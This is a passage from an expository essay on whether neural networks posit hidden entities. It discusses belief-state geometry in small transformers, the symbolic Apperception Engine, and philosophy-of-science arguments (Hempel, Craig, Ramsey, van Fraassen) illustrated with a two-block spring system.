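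No single layer contained the belief geometry, which appeared only when all the layers were read together. This fits the theory, because the last layer has to produce the next token's probabilities and can discard other information.

A network can solve this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite an example, a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. Training happened to find a network in which a simple probe can read the belief states. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network updates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule, so a reader who accepts both experiments could still doubt that the network uses these activations to make its predictions.

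### How a transformer approximates the update

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, took up that question for Mess3. The exact update is sequential, with each belief built from the one before, while a transformer handles all positions at once. Its attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens, can only add up weighted contributions. In a one-layer transformer, Piotrowski and colleagues found attention computing something close to

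$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. This starts from the belief of someone who has seen nothing and adds a separate correction for each token, ignoring how the tokens combine. The result is a fractal, but the wrong one. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then bends it into nearly the correct shape.

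Under the theory, the influence of a token $n$ steps back should be proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the chance of switching to each other state. When $x$ is above one third, $1-3x$ is negative, so the influence should alternate in sign from one step to the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory also predicts that a transformer with one attention head should fail in this case. Such transformers did form an incomplete belief geometry and predict worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems. This ties the geometry to how well the network predicts, although the experiment didn't alter the activations directly. The work covers only small transformers and one family of processes, and the bending step is still not fully understood.

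### More processes and more architectures

The basic finding also appears in other small networks. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the predicted geometry in transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, while untrained networks fitted it badly. The researchers also used processes that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate. One such process needs only a single quantum bit of memory, and an observer can track it with a few numbers using the mathematics of quantum states. Ordinary networks trained on its output had activations arranged in that compact form. The networks themselves are not quantum, but their activations are lists of numbers that can follow the same equations.

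Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied a source with several hidden parts. They ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs, so that each combination became one of 432 arbitrary tokens that showed no sign of having parts. Representing beliefs about each process takes two dimensions, so tracking the five separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$. Tracking all the joint combinations takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$. In the trained network, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

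The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the separate representation slightly inaccurate. The networks still learned it early in training and only later used more dimensions. So this kind of network seems to have an inductive bias towards representing its source as made of parts.

Separating five hidden processes in an undivided stream is more interesting for a debate about positing than another fractal, because it is closer to what people do when they divide the world into things. But in these experiments, the belief about each process corresponded exactly to the odds for that process's next output. The experiments therefore share the weakness of Mess3, and Random-Random-XOR remains the better test of whether networks keep more than immediate predictions.

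### From toy processes to text

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The experimenters also needed to know the hidden states to fit the map, and nobody can write down the hidden states of English. Beliefs about those states would have more dimensions than a language model has room for, so it could hold them only in compressed form.

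Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a known hidden variable to otherwise ordinary writing. While an existing language model wrote the text, Jerpelea shifted its activations at every token in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but occasionally switched to a neighbour on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. An ideal observer, given the first model's exact probabilities, could identify the active direction 76% of the time. A linear probe on the new network's best layer identified it 58% of the time and matched the probabilities the ideal observer assigned to the directions with $R^2 = 0.49$.

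However, a control network reached $R^2 = 0.41$ on the same documents after training on text that used the same eight directions but jumped at random from one to any other. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising which direction has influenced the recent text, and learning the ring adds only about 0.08. A defender of the clustering view could fairly call the larger share pattern recognition.

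The network's activations did reflect the ring in another way, though. Jerpelea averaged them for each of the eight states, using only text from before the first switch, and tested which circular order of the states best fit the averages. The true order fit best out of 2,520 possible orders, but only in the network trained on the ring. That network seems to have learned which state tends to follow which. This evidence is correlational, as Jerpelea says, and comes from a single set-up.

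The evidence is even thinner for a language model trained on real text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Levinson tested whether a position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

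One of the five candidates seems to follow grammatical person. It also had the highest score, 0.42, when Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and checked whether the text changed to match, but a random group reached 0.36. The candidate passed the prediction test only near the corners, where a mixture of states matters least. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Even if they are confirmed, grammatical person would be a poor example of a hidden entity, since pronouns often make it plain.

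### Clusters of pasts

Causal states are classes of histories, so sorting histories into them is a kind of clustering. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that every method of prediction sorts histories into groups, one for each prediction it makes. Showing that a network clusters therefore can't show that it fails to track hidden states, because the best possible tracker clusters too. The paper also describes a program for finding such groups in data. The program's stated purpose is to "know the hidden mechanisms that make the forecasts work".

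The idea is also older than computational mechanics. Shalizi (2006) lists several constructions of the same kind. The earliest is the "statistical relevance basis" that the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon described in 1971.

These groups are defined by what comes next, and appearance matters only as far as it bears on that, whereas k-means groups inputs by how similar they are. In Zero-One-Random, "010" and "011" belong to the same group even though they end in different tokens, because a 0 and then a 1 must follow both. "01" and "11" belong to different groups even though both end in 1. The case that image classifiers only cluster was about grouping by appearance, so it doesn't cover this kind of grouping by consequence.

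Mess3 makes it harder to argue that a group of pasts only summarizes the input. The process has three hidden states, but an observer can hold an unlimited number of beliefs about them, because more tokens keep producing new ones. The hidden states are therefore not groups of histories. And since any state can produce any token, no history ever leads to a corner of the triangle, where the observer would be certain of the state. The network's activations are arranged in relation to these three states, even though its input never establishes which one the process is in.

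Such a state can also be wrong about something, which Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya denied of feed-forward image networks. After "BB", the machine is in a state other than the one that favours B about one time in forty, and later tokens will then move the belief away from the B-favouring state.

However, the experimenters supplied the triangle. They found a cloud of points with the right shape in the network, and they chose the corners because they had built the process. Many other hidden Markov models would emit exactly the same sequences but have different corners around the same cloud. Riechers and colleagues used three processes, two of which no finite hidden Markov model can generate. Those two have no finite set of corners, yet the networks learned them. This suggests that training produces a compact summary of possible futures, which people may or may not be able to interpret as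 a belief about a definite set of hidden conditions.

Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use "causal" in the term "causal state" in the weakest sense available, David Hume's, in which one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. In that sense, a falling barometer would qualify as part of the causal state for a storm. Pearl's objection therefore still applies to a network that has learned its causal states perfectly from passive records.

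The argument also implies that prediction does not require a network to distinguish hidden situations that lead to the same future observations, however else they differ. Networks trained on games do seem to merge positions that allow the same legal moves. Similarly, the pull on Uranus left Neptune's mass and distance so uncertain that a network trained only to predict the longitude of Uranus would have gained little by distinguishing the planet Le Verrier predicted from the real one.

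## The case that positing entities needs an explicit theory

In *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2019), Richard Evans, a researcher at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and his colleagues ask what it takes to make sense of a stream of sensor readings, and they treat good prediction as a by-product. They assume that making sense of the readings means building a symbolic theory of them, with objects that persist, properties that change and general laws for the changes. Following John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, they add that some sequences only become intelligible once the theory includes objects that no sensor detects.

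Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* that the latent states of neural networks don't posit unobservable entities. A network computes its latent state from the input, so they consider the state "nothing more than a summary, a distillation, of the sensory given". As it stands, this argument would also rule out a program that builds a theory from sensor readings, because that program computes its theory from its input too. If there is a difference, it has to lie in what the theory contains. This is easy to check for the group's own program, the Apperception Engine, because people can read its output.

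### What a theory consists of

The engine receives a sequence $S = (S_1, S_2, \dots)$. Each $S_t$ is a set of facts about one time step, such as $on(a)$, which means that sensor $a$ is on. Some readings may be missing. The engine returns a theory $\theta = (\phi, I, R, C)$ with four parts:

- $\phi$ is the vocabulary: the types of thing, the individual objects, and the properties and relations they can have.
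- $I$ is the set of initial conditions, the facts that hold at the first step.
- $R$ is the set of rules. A static rule, written with $\rightarrow$, draws a conclusion about the same step. A causal rule, written here with $\Rightarrow$, draws one about the next step.
- $C$ is the set of constraints, for example that every sensor is either on or off and never both.

Rules may contain only variables, not names of particular objects, so a law that holds for one object holds for every object of its type. A fact stays true until an incompatible fact replaces it. Running the rules forward from $I$ produces a complete history, the trace $\tau(\theta) = (A_1, A_2, \dots)$, and the theory explains the readings if $S_t \subseteq A_t$ at every step. The trace may contain any number of facts that are absent from the readings, so a theory can include hidden things.

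Explaining the readings is not enough, in the group's view. The theory must also be unified, a demand that Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of raw input*, take from Immanuel Kant's account of how a mind combines its perceptions into one experience. They set four conditions:

1. Spatial unity: at every step, a chain of relations connects any two objects.
2. Conceptual unity: every property and relation appears in some constraint.
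3. Static unity: every state satisfies all the constraints and static rules.
4. Temporal unity: causal rules connect each state to the next.

Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence has a unified theory, but the theory their proof constructs can be worthless. For a sensor that alternates between on and off for seven steps, the proof introduces seven hidden properties, $p_1$ to $p_7$. The sensor passes through them in order, and a separate rule for each one sets the sensor to on or off. This theory is explicit and meets all four conditions, but its hidden properties are only names for moments in time. So putting a theory into symbols is not enough to make it do more than label.

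As a safeguard, the engine searches for the shortest theory, measured by the number of facts in $I$ plus the number of statements in all the rules of $R$. The theory with seven invented properties gets longer with every new reading, while two rules, that on leads to off and that off leads to on, cover the sequence at any length.

### An object that no sensor reports

The group's main example has two sensors, $a$ and $b$, and ten time steps. A question mark represents a missing reading. The bottom row belongs to one of the theories that explain the data.

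| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| $b$ | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |
| $c$ (no sensor) | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |

That theory adds a third object, $c$, of the same type as the two sensors. It arranges the three in a ring by means of an invented relation $r$, where $r(X,Y)$ means that $Y$ comes after $X$:

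$$I = \{on(a),\ on(b),\ off(c),\ r(a,b),\ r(b,c),\ r(c,a)\}$$

$$on(X) \wedge r(X,Y) \Rightarrow on(Y), \qquad off(X) \wedge r(X,Y) \Rightarrow off(Y)$$

Each object takes the state that the previous object had one step earlier. Starting from $I$, the rules reproduce every reading in the table and fill the gaps: both sensors were on at step 1, $a$ was off at step 5, $b$ was off at step 9, and both are on at step 10. The theory has six facts and two rules of three statements each, so its size is 12.

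Evans and colleagues compare this theory with two others. In one, which has a complexity of 16, $a$ and $b$ are separate machines that cycle through three invented states. In the other, which has a complexity of 17, the sensors move across three fixed cells, two black and one white. All three theories make the same predictions about the sensors but posit different entities.

The object $c$ is a weak case of positing, though. In the trace, $c$ is off exactly when $a$ and $b$ are both on, so the visible readings always determine its value, and it fails the first of the tests that separate a posited entity from a label. Prediction doesn't require $c$ either, because the current readings of $a$ and $b$ always determine the next ones. The reason to posit $c$ is that it makes the theory shorter.

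How much shorter depends on what the engine starts with. It searches through templates, which limit the objects, properties, variables and rules that a theory may use, starting with a small one and trying larger ones, some with an extra property and some with an extra object. For each template, a general-purpose logic solver finds the shortest unified theory that explains the readings, and the engine keeps the best theory found before time runs out. In one run on these readings, the starting template included a "grid" to which every sensor had to belong. The engine first found a theory with two invented properties and later one with an invented third sensor. Both have a length of 15 by the group's formula, because attaching the extra sensor to the grid added enough length to cancel its advantage.

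Like Le Verrier, the engine has to decide whether to add another object of a known kind, and it decides by counting symbols.

### A better example, from letters

A letter puzzle requires the engine to infer more hidden structure. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised a set of sequences called Seek Whence, in which the solver has to predict the next symbol. In the letter version, his favourite hard case begins b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e. The sequence repeats "b, something, b", with the middle letter advancing through the alphabet, but the run of five b's makes this pattern hard to see.

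The engine had one sensor, which reports the current letter, and knew the order of the alphabet. The first template that allowed a solution had three hidden objects. In the theory that Evans and colleagues report, the sensor moves round a ring of these objects and displays the letter that each one holds. Two of them always hold b. The third starts with a and moves on by one letter after each visit:

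$$part(X,Y) \wedge p(Y,L) \rightarrow value(X,L)$$

$$part(X,Y) \wedge r(Y,Y_2) \Rightarrow part(X,Y_2)$$

$$part(X,Y) \wedge q_1(Y) \wedge p(Y,L) \wedge succ(L,L_2) \Rightarrow p(Y,L_2)$$

Here $part(X,Y)$ means that sensor $X$ is at object $Y$, $p(Y,L)$ means that object $Y$ holds letter $L$, $succ(L,L_2)$ means that $L_2$ follows $L$ in the alphabet, and $q_1$ marks the object whose letter advances.

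These hidden objects do better on the tests than $c$ did. When the sensor shows b, the third object may hold b, d or some later letter, so the same reading can occur with different hidden values. The object also keeps its letter while the sensor is elsewhere. The two objects that hold b have the same letter and the same invented property, but they are separate objects in the theory. Lopes, following Quine, required this ability to distinguish one thing seen twice from two things that look alike, and argued that a convolutional network lacks it.

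### Predicate invention

The use of hidden properties in these theories comes from inductive logic programming, an older branch of machine learning in which a program searches for logical rules that account for a set of facts. A predicate is a property or relation, such as "on" or "father of", and predicate invention lets the program use predicates that do not occur in its data.

A system by Tomer Ullman and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues discuss as close to their own, shows what this achieves. Given the facts of a family tree, in terms such as father, mother, husband and grandfather, it can replace them with a few underlying relations:

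$$father(X,Y) \leftarrow parent(X,Y),\ male(X)$$

The system could also produce a trivial theory by inventing a hidden copy of every visible relation, so that "father" follows from "hidden father". As with the seven invented moments, only the preference for short theories rules this out. Ullman and colleagues also tried their system on simplified theories of magnetism. But it invents only predicates, and Evans and colleagues say that inventing objects has been explored much less.

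Sometimes a theory in the engine's language has to contain an invented predicate. Suppose a sensor reads $p$ at the first two steps and $q$ at every step after that. A rule that turns $p$ into $q$ would already act at step 2, where the reading is still $p$. The engine's solution adds two hidden properties, $r$ and $s$, and starts from $p(a)$ and $r(a)$:

$$r(X) \Rightarrow s(X), \qquad p(X) \wedge s(X) \Rightarrow q(X)$$

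The sensor reads $p$ at both step 1 and step 2, but its hidden property changes from $r$ to $s$. The reading can change to $q$ only once the sensor has $s$. Evans and colleagues conclude that hidden information is unavoidable here.

Rules need $r$ and $s$ only if they look back a single step. A system with access to the last two readings could learn that two $p$'s in a row lead to $q$, without needing $r$ or $s$. A transformer can do this too, so the argument covers only systems that cannot look back at earlier input, such as recurrent networks.

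### How well the engine predicts

Evans and colleagues tested the engine on five kinds of task. They counted a task as solved only if the engine got every withheld reading right. For three of the five kinds of task, they also reported scores for a small feed-forward network, a recurrent network and a simple rule that repeats the last reading.

| Domain | Tasks | Average input (bits) | Engine | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network | Repeat last reading |
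|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 256 | 154 | 97.3% | 15.5% | 3.3% | 29.2% |
| Rhythms and tunes | 30 | 214 | 73.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Letter sequences | 30 | 28 | 76.7% | 17.9% | 18.7% | 33.3% |
| Binding | 20 | 266 | 85.0% | – | – | – |
| Occlusion | 20 | 109 | 90.0% | – | – | – |

Each cellular automaton is a ring of eleven cells, and each cell turns on or off depending on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The engine received the state of every cell but was not told which cells were neighbours, so it had to posit that relation. For Rule 110, which is known for its complex behaviour, it needed only two laws: an "off" cell turns on if its right neighbour is on, and an "on" cell turns off if both neighbours are on. In the seven automata it got wrong, the engine found a unified theory that explained the readings but predicted the wrong next step. With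 the rhythms and tunes, it failed only when it ran out of time or memory.

The large performance gap between the engine and the networks is weak evidence about whether networks can posit entities. Evans and colleagues trained each network from scratch on the one short sequence it had to continue, because the engine also sees only one. They acknowledge that this explains the networks' weak results, and they call it the only fair comparison. Repeating the last reading beat both networks in two of the three domains, so the networks had learned almost nothing. The feed-forward network had two hidden layers of 20 units and saw only the two previous steps.

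The engine started each sequence with a language for laws, a set of unity conditions and templates chosen for the domain. A fairer comparison would use a network already trained on many other sequences. The baselines date from 2019 and 2020, and their scores don't indicate what such a network could do.

The claim that the engine matches human performance also rests on a loose comparison. Evans and colleagues set its results on the 30 letter sequences against results they cite from 25 students on another set of Seek Whence problems.

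### What the templates supplied

The binding and occlusion tasks seem most relevant to hidden entities. Binding means attributing readings from different senses to one object, as when someone connects a siren with the sight of an ambulance. In the tests, light and touch sensors took readings from the cells of an automaton. The group allowed no direct relation between any two sensors, so spatial unity required the sensors to be connected through other objects. The engine found theories that placed each sensor at a cell and gave laws for the cells.

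However, the starting template already listed the eleven cells and the relations that could join sensors to them, so the designers had supplied what would be called slots in a neural architecture. The engine had to work out how the cells were arranged, which sensor belonged to which cell, and what laws they followed. Evans and colleagues correctly point out that their general search would eventually reach every such template, but each run has a four-hour limit and could end before the search reaches the right one.

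In the occlusion tasks, objects move left or right along the rows of a grid, and an eye at the bottom of each column sees only the nearest object above it. The engine had to infer the positions of the hidden objects. It found laws such as "objects of type $p_1$ move right one cell at every step", and used hidden properties as counters for objects that move every second step. Again the template listed the objects, and the readings identified each one by name whenever it was visible, so the engine never had to decide whether a reappearing object was the one that had disappeared. The task therefore resembles tracking a known ball behind a screen rather than discovering Neptune. Evans and colleagues say that networks struggle with occlusion, but they report no network's score on these tasks. Researchers have separately studied how networks trained on video handle occlusion.

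The evidence for the Kantian conditions is mixed. When Evans and colleagues removed conceptual unity, accuracy fell to 5.3% on the automata and 0% on the tunes. But this follows from how the language works, because without constraints no facts are incompatible, so no fact ever stops being true and a sensor that has been both on and off stays both. Removing spatial unity, the condition that makes the binding theories include hidden objects, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on the automata and 3.4 on the letters, and did not lower it on the tunes. The researchers accept that some domains may not need spatial unity, but they report these tests only for the domains in which they also ran the networks, so its effect on the binding tasks, where it should matter most, remains untested.

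### Noise and size

A system that can invent properties can also invent unnecessary ones. Evans and colleagues gave the engine twenty readings from one sensor, all $p$ except for a single $q$ at step 3. The engine invented three hidden properties to count the steps up to the exception, where a person would suspect a faulty reading. Le Verrier made a similar mistake when he posited the planet Vulcan, although his observations were good.

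The group therefore built a version that may dismiss some readings as errors, at a price:

$$cost_{noise}(\theta) = len(\theta) + \beta \sum_{t} \lvert S_t - \tau(\theta)_t \rvert$$

The first term is the length of the theory, the sum counts the readings that the theory fails to reproduce, and $\beta$ sets the weight of each failure. On ten simple sequences, this version reached 88% accuracy with up to 30% of the readings mislabelled, whereas the original dropped to chance if any were wrong. But this version needed about 30 steps to find the pattern in clean data, compared with about ten for the original.

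Two other limits are harder to remove. The engine's laws are deterministic, and it settles on one theory instead of assigning probabilities to several, so it has no counterpart to the belief states that transformers form for Mess3. The search also grows quickly, because the number of ways to apply a rule rises exponentially with the number of variables in it. The engine does give its solver a much smaller program than ILASP, a leading system for learning logic programs, does. For one eleven-cell automaton, the program was 83 megabytes, against almost 6.5 gigabytes for ILASP. Evans and colleagues still describe the engine as restricted to small and medium-sized problems.

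### From symbols to pixels

The first version also needed someone to convert sensory data into symbols, because a camera produces pixels, not facts such as $on(a)$. *Making sense of raw input* removes this limit by adding a neural network that sorts raw inputs into classes, which then serve as the facts that the theory has to explain.

Evans and colleagues combine networks and logic by describing a network in a logic program, whereas the usual approach is to imitate logical inference inside a network. They use a binary network, in which every weight and activation is 0 or 1, and a unit switches on if at least half of its inputs match its weights. A logic program can describe such a network exactly, so the solver can search for the weights and the theory together, and the theory can influence what the network treats as similar.

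Their smallest example starts from the sequence a, b, a, b, a, b. They write each a as either 00 or 01 and each b as either 10 or 11, so that the engine receives

$$00,\ 10,\ 01,\ 11,\ 01,\ 10.$$

The network has to sort these into two classes, $p$ and $q$. The engine scores each combination of network and theory by

$$-cost(\theta) + \sum_{t} \log_2 \frac{1}{n_t},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of different inputs that share a class with the input at step $t$. The second term penalises a network that puts everything together. The winning combination groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. Its theory starts from $p$ and has two laws, $p(X) \Rightarrow q(X)$ and $q(X) \Rightarrow p(X)$, at a cost of 5. Every class has two members, so the sum is $-6$ and the total $-11$. Putting all four inputs into one class needs a theory of cost 1, because nothing ever changes, but the sum falls to $-12$ and the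 total to $-13$.

The example also bears on Husserl's objection to accounts of concepts based on similarity. The input 00 differs from both 01 and 10 by one digit, so resemblance alone gives no reason to group it with one rather than the other. Grouping by the second digit would produce classes of the same size, but the sequence would then read $p, p, q, q, q, p$, which takes a longer theory with hidden properties to explain. The relevant similarity is therefore the one that allows the simpler law, and nobody has to supply labels or decide in advance which differences to ignore.

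The group tested the combined system on sequences of noisy images of handwritten digits, on the puzzle game Sokoban shown as noisy pixels, and on ambiguous data whose spatial layout it was not given. They say it is the first system to learn provably correct rules of a non-trivial game from raw pixels, and that it needed fewer than two dozen recorded games. This answers the complaint that the engine depends on ready-made symbols. It is weaker evidence on the question of hidden entities, since everything in Sokoban is visible. The designers still specify the number of classes, the starting vocabulary and the initial constraints.

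### Whether the theory has to be explicit

The engine adds objects and properties that are absent from its input, for a stated reason, and anyone can read what it has added. This shows that an explicit theory is one way to posit something, but the argument requires it to be the only way, which Evans and colleagues assume without proof. The transformer trained on Random-Random-XOR represented belief states without an explicit theory.

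Their stronger argument concerns generality. In the ring of three sensors, the same pair of laws governs $a$, $b$ and $c$ because the laws use variables instead of naming particular sensors. Whatever the engine learns about visible objects therefore also applies to invisible ones, much as Newton's law applied to Neptune before anyone had seen it. Marcus asked for variables of this kind. A probe that reads a hidden state from a network's activations doesn't show whether the network uses the same law for seen and unseen things or has learned a separate routine for each. To find out, researchers would have to change the hidden thing, or put it in a new setting, and check whether the network's predictions follow the same law.

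## The case that prediction alone never settles on one hidden entity

Evans and colleagues' three theories of the same two sensors posit different things but make the same predictions. In such cases the Apperception Engine chooses the shorter theory, but a shorter theory isn't necessarily true.

Instrumentalists and researchers in causal representation learning both accept that prediction leaves this kind of choice open, but they draw different conclusions. Instrumentalists hold that a hidden entity is only an aid to prediction, so once the predictions are right, there is nothing more to get right. Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the causes behind raw data such as images. Its researchers think there is a right answer, but that finding it takes more than passively collected data.

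### Two masses and one equation

A small mechanical system shows what both groups have in mind. A spring joins a wall to a block, and another spring joins that block to a second one. Each block has a mass of one unit, each spring has a stiffness of one unit, and there is no friction. A sensor records only the first block's distance from its resting place, $x_1$. If $x_2$ is the same distance for the second block, Newton's laws give

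$$x_1'' = -2x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_2'' = x_1 - x_2,$$

where two primes mean acceleration. The first equation can be rearranged as $x_2 = x_1'' + 2x_1$. Differentiating this twice gives $x_2'' = x_1'''' + 2x_1''$, and putting both expressions into the second equation gives

$$x_1'''' + 3x_1'' + x_1 = 0.$$

The second block no longer appears in the equation. Anyone with a good enough record of the first block can predict its motion from this equation as well as from the original two. The motion is a mixture of two regular vibrations, with periods of about 3.9 and 10.2 time units.

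The information about the second block is still present, though. The original equations need four starting numbers, the position and velocity of each block, and the single equation also needs four, $x_1$ and its first three derivatives. A system that kept only the visible block's current position and velocity would predict badly. So prediction does show that the current reading is missing two numbers.

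It doesn't establish what is missing. Suppose the hidden block has a mass of only a quarter, and both springs are half as stiff. With $y$ for the hidden block's position, the equations become

$$x_1'' = -x_1 + \tfrac12 y, \qquad y'' = 2x_1 - 2y,$$

and eliminating $y$ gives exactly the same equation for $x_1$. In fact any hidden mass up to 1.25 units can produce it, given suitable springs. Le Verrier had a similar problem with the mass and distance of his planet. Someone could also leave out the second block altogether and describe $x_1$ as the sum of two vibrations that run independently of each other.

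The position of the unit-mass block is $x_1'' + 2x_1$, and that of the quarter-mass block is $2x_1'' + 2x_1$. If a linear probe can read $x_1$ and $x_1''$ from a network's activations, it can read both hidden positions equally well. A probe that recovers the true position therefore doesn't show that the network has settled on it rather than the false one.

If someone catches the second block as it passes its resting place and holds it there, then $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1'' = -2x_1$, so the first block vibrates with a single period of about 4.4. The single equation still predicts two vibrations, and it has no term for the held block. The quarter-mass theory gives $x_1'' = -x_1$, with a period of about 6.3. The three accounts, which observation alone could not distinguish, now predict different motions.

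Doubling the second block's mass from one unit to two has a similar effect. The equation for the first block becomes $x_1'''' + 2.5x_1'' + 0.5x_1 = 0$. Someone with the original pair of equations can predict this by changing one number, but someone with only the single equation has no reason to expect its two coefficients to change and can't tell by how much.

### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, asked why scientists use hidden things if their aim is to connect one observation with another. One of his examples is the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. It has exceptions, since some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. Under a better law, a solid floats if its specific gravity (its weight divided by its volume) is lower than the liquid's. If specific gravity counts as hidden, this law connects measured weights and volumes to an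 observable result through a hidden quantity. But people can remove that hidden step by writing "weight divided by volume" wherever the law mentions specific gravity.

Hempel found the same complaint among psychologists. Clark Hull asked why anyone should use several equations where one would do. B. F. Skinner argued that if a stimulus determines an inner state, and the inner state determines a response, psychologists can skip the inner state and study how the response depends on the stimulus. Hempel turned this into a dilemma about a theory's hidden terms, whose purpose is to connect observations. They are unnecessary if they fail to do this, and also if they succeed, because a law that connects those observations directly could replace them.

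Specific gravity can be defined in terms of measurable things, but temperature is a harder case. If scientists define it as the reading of a mercury thermometer, nothing has a temperature above mercury's boiling point or below its freezing point. If they treat the reading as one sign of temperature among several, they can add other thermometers later. Hempel thinks scientists do work this way, taking the observable signs to be symptoms of something that exists independently. He doesn't think the example proves that definitions are impossible, since scientists could always change the definition.

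A theorem by the logician William Craig removes hidden terms even where no definition is available. If a theory is written formally enough for a computer to check its proofs, the computer can list the theory's consequences one by one, and a filter can keep those that mention only observable things. There may be no way to tell whether a given sentence will ever appear on this endless list, so the list isn't yet a usable set of axioms. Craig replaces the $n$-th sentence with the same sentence repeated $n$ times, joined by "and". To check a candidate, one counts the repetitions and runs the computer until it reaches that entry. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, states the general result that if a procedure can list a theory's theorems, the theory has axioms that a procedure can recognise.

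Hempel accepts the theorem but thinks science would be foolish to use it. The new axioms are always infinite in number and amount to a list of every observable consequence of the old theory. Craig himself wrote that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". It also seems important that the list comes from the theory it replaces. For the two blocks, Craig's list would include correct entries for holding the second block and for doubling its weight, if those actions can be described in observable terms, and in this respect it is better than the single equation. But someone needs the theory with the second block in it to generate those entries.

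Hempel's other objection is that Craig's method loses inferences that fall short of proof. In his simplified example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. According to the theory, it also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with this property bursts into flame in warmer air. The five signs don't prove that a sample is white phosphorus, so no observable prediction follows from the theory by logic alone, and Craig's method would leave only empty truths of logic. Yet a chemist who found all five signs would reasonably conclude that the sample was white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire in air warmer than 30°C.

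A neural network could learn to predict the fire directly from the five signs, but it would need examples in which samples with those signs had burned. The chemist can use the theory to predict the fire without such examples, by applying what people learned from other samples.

Hempel concludes that the dilemma wrongly assumes a theory's only purpose is to connect observations by deduction. But he doesn't think every hidden term is justified. He imagines a "theory" of learning that consists of postulates from an unrelated branch of geometry, plus one statement that if those postulates hold, then so do all the known facts about learning. The theory implies all those facts, but its hidden terms are useless. The seven invented properties in Evans and colleagues' worthless sensor theory were useless in much the same way.

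### Keeping the entity and dropping its name

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed another way to rewrite a theory, which is to replace each hidden term with "there is something that". For the two blocks this gives

$$\exists y:\quad x_1'' = -2x_1 + y \ \text{ and }\ y'' = x_1 - y.$$

Ramsey compared theories to a story that begins "Once upon a time", whose later sentences have no complete meaning outside the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives the main result, that a theory rewritten in this form, called its Ramsey sentence, has exactly the same observable consequences as the original.

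Hempel thought that a Ramsey sentence avoids hidden entities "only in letter", because anyone who asserts it still asserts that something of the right kind exists. This assertion adds very little if $y$ can be any function of time. In that case, whenever the first block obeys the single equation, the function $x_1'' + 2x_1$ meets both conditions, whether or not there is a second block, so the Ramsey sentence for the quarter-mass theory is also true. To claim more than that the first block obeys the single equation, a person has to add that $y$ is the position of a body, something that has mass and that a hand could hold.

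Measuring the hidden quantity doesn't help if the measurement relies on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Joseph Sneed with a clear statement of this problem, using force as an example. Every method of measuring force relies on some law of mechanics, so checking the law requires force values that can only be found by using the law. With one sensor on the first block, the second block's position can only be calculated from one of the equations of motion. The unit-mass and quarter-mass theories give different positions from the same record, and the record can't show which is correct.

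### Belief and manipulation

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is more moderate than the view that hidden entities are mere tools. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, he holds that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. For him, accepting a theory means believing it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. He reads theories literally, so a claim about electrons is true or false. A scientist can use the claim without believing it, and believing it goes beyond what science requires but isn't irrational.

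The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises van Fraassen's supporters not to rely heavily on examples like the two blocks, partly because of a point made by Gideon Rosen. We can't use the evidence to date to choose between the hypothesis that a theory fits everything observable, past and future, and the hypothesis that it fits everything observed so far. If a tie in the evidence ruled out belief in a hidden block, it would also rule out belief in tomorrow's predictions, which instrumentalists want to keep. Van Fraassen's own reason for withholding belief in hidden entities is caution. He argues that believing a theory is empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, but that this doesn't oblige anyone to go further.

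His notion of adequacy covers all actual observable events, including those that nobody records. If someone holds the second block, a theory that predicts the wrong result isn't adequate. If nobody ever interferes with the block, and nobody could see it, the unit-mass and quarter-mass theories are equally adequate, and on his view choosing between them is not part of the aim of science.

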